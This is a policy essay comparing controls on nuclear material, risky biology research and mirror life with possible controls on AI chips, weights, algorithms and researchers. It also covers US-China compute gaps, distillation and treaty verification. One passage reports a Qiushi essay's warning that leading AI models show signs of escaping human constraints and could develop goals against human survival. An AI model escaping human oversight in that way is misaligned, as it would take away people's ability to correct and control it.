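The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were easy to measure, but they lasted only as long as the political agreement behind them. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stockpile at 300 kg, and IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. By June 2025, Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment sites, and for months afterwards inspectors could not verify where the material was.

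#### Where nuclear controls failed

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, developed its reactor programme while a member, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network could supply whole systems by having workshops in several countries make separate parts.

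Iraq's case is the most relevant to choosing which precursors to control. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets. American engineers had used this method in the Second World War, then abandoned it as inefficient, and much of the design was public. Export controls focused on newer and better methods, so Iraq's purchases attracted little attention. An unfashionable line of AI research could escape notice for the same reason.

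Even so, nuclear controls have done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Controls on material are only part of the reason, since many countries that could have built a bomb, such as Germany and Japan, had American protection and chose not to. But making enough material usually took a country years, which gave diplomats time, and other governments often found out about a programme before it finished.

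### Biology: from Asilomar to mirror life

Biologists have had to restrict experiments rather than materials, because a dangerous microbe can grow from a sample too small to see and knowledge of how to alter one spreads through papers and students. This makes biology a much closer parallel to AI research than plutonium is.

#### Asilomar

In the early 1970s researchers learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and laboratories largely did so. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

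They matched precautions to the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes, had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

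The pause succeeded partly because it lasted only months, applied to a few kinds of experiment, and gave researchers a clear way to resume their work. The field was also small and relied on public grants, and hardly any companies had money at stake. AI companies in 2026 would lose billions by stopping, and no single funder can set rules for them.

#### The pause on virus research

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said such work could help scientists recognise a coming pandemic, while opponents feared it could start one. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers who already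 had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted about half of them.

To decide which projects the pause covered, officials had to predict the results of experiments. In 2016 the NIH concluded that a grant for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside the pause, because it did not expect the work to make the viruses more dangerous. Critics disputed that judgement after the Covid-19 pandemic began. Officials applying MIRI's draft AI treaty would have to make similar predictions about training methods.

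The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. In July 2026 it made the rules much stricter again. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for seven categories of "dangerous gain-of-function research", including work that could help a microbe spread or evade the immune system. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a shift from rules based mainly on lists of microbes to rules based on consequences. The ban can now apply to any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing a listed outcome and could do serious harm to society. Borderline projects go to an independent review body, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

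This change resembles adding a general purpose criterion to a schedule, except that it depends on what the research might cause rather than what the researcher intends. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, welcomes its review of borderline cases because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. Such review also creates uncertainty, and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control of such research, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. About half of the 40 projects the government had already suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

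The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). It mostly leaves purely computational biology alone. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead monitor how researchers combine AI with biology.

#### Mirror-image bacteria

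Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things almost always use only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are built from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned in *Science* that creating one might be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

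Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been trying to build such a cell. The synthetic biologists Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began around 2018 and now think the work should stop unless strong evidence shows it to be safe. Stopping meant giving up a scientific goal but no product, because a mirror bacterium has little practical use.

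But its precursors are very useful. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The body's enzymes break such molecules down slowly, so a drug can work for longer. Biologists are also learning to build simple cells from non-living parts. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. SpudCell uses ordinary molecules, but the skills needed to build it could one day help someone build a mirror cell.

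The synthetic biologist Sebastian Oehm says in Roberts's *Mirror Microbes* that much of the work bringing mirror life closer is done for other purposes. Makers of graphics chips and translation software contributed to general AI in the same way.

Scientists agree much more about mirror cells themselves than about where research toward them should stop. The mirror ribosome is a particularly hard case. Ribosomes are the structures in cells that build proteins, and a mirror version could make long mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can. That would help drug developers, but it would also provide a central part of a mirror cell. A ban that began with mirror amino acids would block useful medicine while the danger was still remote. A ban on only finished, self-replicating cells would protect the medicine but might leave legal research just a short step from catastrophe.

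RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which research to restrict and which to monitor. A RAND team is trying to fill this gap by assessing each technical step, interviewing experts and forecasting how events might unfold over ten years. The project resembles the maps of AI milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone proposed, but it has a much clearer endpoint, because biologists know what a bacterium contains, while AI researchers do not know what general AI would require.

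Governments have begun with the end product, mirror organisms. The US policy of July 2026 classes their creation as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. Earlier in the year, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for a global forum, and a UNESCO bioethics committee called for a precautionary moratorium. Scientists discussed the subject further in Singapore in late September. As of the autumn, no binding global ban existed, and funding rules left out much privately financed work. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urge American policymakers to start on laws and treaties now, because these take so long, and to pursue quicker measures alongside them.

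The Straits Times article suggests replacing the single red line with scrutiny that increases and becomes strict when a project starts to combine capabilities that are harmless separately. This would suit general AI, since text prediction and reinforcement learning proved most powerful together. A regulator who looked for combinations would not need to ban either method, but would need to see laboratories' work before publication.

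### When precursor controls work

The cases suggest several conditions that favour success. Inspectors could track plutonium because it is a physical substance they can count. The 1995 action against methamphetamine worked quickly because a few suppliers dominated the market. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention can be strict because its chemicals have hardly any peaceful uses, while governments have to control thiodiglycol and cold medicines less strictly because they have legitimate uses. Finally, a control lasts only if users lack good substitutes, as the history of permanganate shows.

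The table scores four precursors of general AI against these conditions, with weapons material and pseudoephedrine for comparison. The scores are rough judgements.

| Precursor | Physical | Countable | Few suppliers | Few legitimate uses | Few substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Pseudoephedrine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
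| Advanced AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Model weights | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Algorithms | No | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Skilled researchers | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a control can fail when just one condition is missing. Pseudoephedrine meets three of the five conditions, but producers still made methamphetamine without it.

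#### Chips

In the table, chips are closer to pseudoephedrine than to uranium, although advocates of limits on computing power often compare them to uranium. Nearly everyone who buys chips has a harmless purpose, and developers can partly replace chips with better algorithms. If a government halved the computing power available to a developer, the developer would regain its previous capability in under five months at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate. This is because 6 raised to the power 0.39 is about 2, so efficiency would double in about 0.39 years. The developer would still be behind where it would have been without the cut, but the delay would be short.

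New sources of chips should take much longer to appear than new sources of pseudoephedrine did. Chemical companies in several countries already made pseudoephedrine, so traffickers only had to find another seller. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build and depends on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can make. Controls on chips are therefore likely to stay effective longer than the drug controls of the 1990s, provided regulators adjust them as algorithms improve. The history of uranium enrichment limits suggests setting chip limits well below the dangerous level from the start.

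#### Weights and algorithms

Developers can lock up a model's weights, but an inventory would not reveal their theft as it would with plutonium, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Competitors may not even need to steal the weights. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread quickly because they are software, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

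Algorithms meet none of the conditions that made nuclear controls work, so the nuclear record offers little support for controlling them. Biology is the better guide. Restrictions on biological research have worked best when they were narrow and brief, and when the researchers believed the work was dangerous.

#### Researchers

Scher and colleagues point out that leading AI researchers are scarce. But researchers have rights that chips do not, they can train others, and they take what they know with them, as Khan did when he left the Netherlands. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists might sell their skills abroad, so in the 1990s they opened a centre in Moscow that paid thousands of them to do civilian research.

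A government could make a similar offer to AI researchers, whether or not it also restricted their work. Matching their salaries would be expensive, since leading AI companies pay far more than bankrupt Soviet institutes did. The offer would also achieve less as AI systems took over research, because the companies could use those systems to replace the people who left.

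## Would work stopped in one country continue in another?

When American states restricted cold medicines, users of methamphetamine apparently bought it from elsewhere. Critics of national limits on AI similarly argue that if one country stops its developers from building general AI, the work will continue abroad.

Work stopped in one country could continue in another in two ways. A restricted company might move its project abroad, and the law would then achieve almost nothing. Or the company might stop, and a foreign competitor might finish the same work later. In that case the law would delay general AI by roughly as long as the competitor was behind. That delay depends on which precursors the competitor lacks and how easily it can get them from other countries.

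### Getting access to chips

Advanced chips are the hardest precursor to move, but many have reached China despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power.

Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia chips that the US had banned from export to China, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

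The American rule of November 2026 is meant to close the remote route, and Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had begun tracking the location of its chips. Tencent's president has said the company's model training will slow. But one consultant expects middlemen may still be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

An American company would find it harder to escape an American ban by moving abroad. It would need thousands of chips in its new country, and the US government could refuse to let it export them. Trump has also said that he will not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). For the largest projects, a foreign competitor is therefore more likely to catch up than an American company is to move.

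### A large gap in hardware and a small one in models

The obvious competitor is China. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that China's difficulty is chips, not electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computation as Chinese chips for the same power, so a Chinese site with as much electricity as an American one would have only about 40% of its computing capacity.

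Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or seven per cent of Colossus 2's. If its chips worked together as efficiently as those that trained Llama 3.1, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. Few models had used that much computation by late 2026. A site far smaller than the largest American one could therefore complete a dangerous training run, unless the danger begins well above 10^26 operations.

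Chinese developers have also begun to do without Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips and runs its own service on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). This is better evidence that Chinese developers can run models without Nvidia than that they can train them, because the Ascend chip DeepSeek uses is better at running models. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of these chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted.

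Huawei's limited supply of high-speed memory is a major obstacle to making more AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia's chips to get nine times as much computation out of each gigabyte as Huawei's by then, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

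According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. Trump has claimed that the American lead is at least a year. Something other than hardware must be helping Chinese developers keep up.

### Training on a rival's answers

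Work might continue through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. They could reuse each answer indefinitely after paying for it once.

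Distillation is legal and common. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, distinguishes ordinary distillation, such as when a company makes a smaller version of its own model, from "adversarial" distillation, which relies on unauthorised access to American systems. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but they have to identify violators among a vast number of ordinary customers.

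Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The Institute for Progress takes a position between these two. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the institute's estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation removes roughly half of that lead. If the institute calculated that half by subtracting the observed lead from the expected one, it also includes any advantage from better Chinese engineering.

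America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation best explains why Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, because the lag would not be so steady if Chinese developers were inventing independently. But they could produce the same pattern by reading American papers and copying the methods. The steady lag is good evidence that Chinese companies learn from American ones, but weaker evidence of how they do so.

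### Weights, papers and people

Open-weight models cross borders even more easily than answers do. Zhou Li (2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as leading Chinese examples. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive and take about six hours to download over a fast office connection. A later ban on training such models, in China or anywhere else, would not remove the copies people already had.

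Research methods also spread from China to the United States. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US congressional commission, notes that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. American secrecy rules would not stop Chinese researchers from publishing, and if American engineers obeyed a research ban, their competitors could still make the same discoveries.

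Researchers can also move. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that Chinese engineers will leave if they cannot get chips. An American ban could drive researchers abroad too, but few countries have enough computing power for them to work on the largest models.

### How two rivals could check on each other

An agreement between the United States and China would deal with the objection directly, if each could tell whether the other was keeping it. Scher and colleagues assume that the two governments will not trust each other, so their draft treaty supports each country's own intelligence gathering as well as joint inspections.

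Owners would first have to register their existing chips, and officials would check the reports against sales records, electricity use and information from whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site, which is called a challenge inspection. All but the smallest groups of chips would have to be kept in monitored facilities. New chips would be easier to track, from the factory onwards.

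At a monitored facility, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers will eventually build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips, which would allow fewer visits and more uses of the chips.

Epoch AI's researchers estimated the electrical capacity of the Horinger site at 286 megawatts without any access to it. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. The site's 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators were roughly consistent with that figure. The researchers then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what chips were inside. A government could do at least as well, so neither country could easily hide a site of that size, though satellite images cannot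 show what the chips are computing.

#### What would be hardest to find

The register would start with a serious gap, because nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate differ by about 1.3 million H100s, enough for about 80 six-month runs of 10^26 operations each. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses foreign computing power unless data centres have to identify their customers. China would have better records than outsiders, but it would have to admit to having chips that its companies obtained illegally.

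Small sites would also be hard to find. A group of 160 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in six months while using about as much electricity as a large supermarket. It would not stand out in satellite images, and inspectors would probably need an informant to locate it.

Even at a declared site, training can look like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors would have to check whether the weights were changing, which requires closer access than measuring power consumption.

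Some work would need no declared site. GLM-5.3 has 743 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit in the memory of ten H100s. A team could run the model on hardware that the draft treaty lets people own without monitoring, and use it to help research better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder as hardware spreads, which is a reason to negotiate early even if the two governments want to postpone any limits.

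### Where governments stood in late 2026

The American position changed during the autumn. At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected international control of AI, and he wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That month he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

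On 20 November, after meeting Xi again, Trump said that AI "may be too super" and that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU reports that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would begin. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, although a verifiable agreement would have to cover them.

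China's government favours international rules in principle. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry said no country or company could solve the problem alone and the United Nations should play the main role. The government has also released a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updates its classification of risks and recommends safeguards. It has backed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted in 2025 and which opened in Shanghai in 2026.

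The strongest Chinese warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals contrary to human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that the essay does not call for slowing down and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view.

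The essay's practical advice is much more cautious than its warning. It blames unilateral export controls for destroying trust, and proposes starting cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This might make later talks easier, but it would give neither country practice in inspecting the other's data centres.

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will sign at a summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles:

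- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can intervene
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham was responding to a letter in which the UK's AI Security Institute said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he also acknowledged the world could not wait until the summit to act. The four principles do not limit training or research, but independent checks on developers could help prepare for a treaty that did, because they would give outsiders regular access to the companies.

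### Can the leading country slow first?

Many critics conclude that limits in one country are self-defeating. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that unilateral controls cannot stop technology from spreading. Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument, since the editorial also attacks American chip controls. But supporters of a halt largely agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

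A six-month delay is short, but it defeats its purpose only if it makes the eventual outcome worse. This could happen if the company that took the lead was less careful, or if the United States lost its influence over a later treaty by giving up its advantage.

The gap in hardware, however, may allow the United States to slow down without losing its lead, if it keeps its chips and protects its models from distillation. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. The company would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competition. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety work can keep up.

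The two sides rely partly on different measurements. The lag between Chinese and American models determines how soon Chinese companies would match the last American system, while the difference in computing power affects how quickly they could go further. Distillation would also help them less once they caught up, because American companies would no longer be producing better models to learn from.

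Suppose that American companies are 12 months from a dangerous capability and Chinese companies are 6.5 months behind them. If the Americans stop and the Chinese continue at the same pace, the capability arrives after 18.5 months, a delay of 6.5 months. But if Chinese progress falls to half its earlier pace once they reach the point where the Americans stopped, the last 12 months of work takes 24, and the capability arrives after 30.5 months, a delay of 18.5 months. The halving is a guess, and it could be far too optimistic if AI speeds up its own development.

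The United States could also slow down without stopping. If its companies advanced at three-quarters of their present speed while China's kept the same pace, a lead of 6.5 months would last for 26 months. They could use that time for safety research or negotiations, but the lead would then be gone and couldn't allow a later slowdown.

Events in 2027 should provide some evidence about how large the lead could become. If Chinese models fall well behind after the new chip restrictions, the case for slowing first will be stronger. If they stay about six months behind, hardware will look less decisive. However, a growing gap would not show how much the chip controls contributed, because American companies are also cracking down on distillation.
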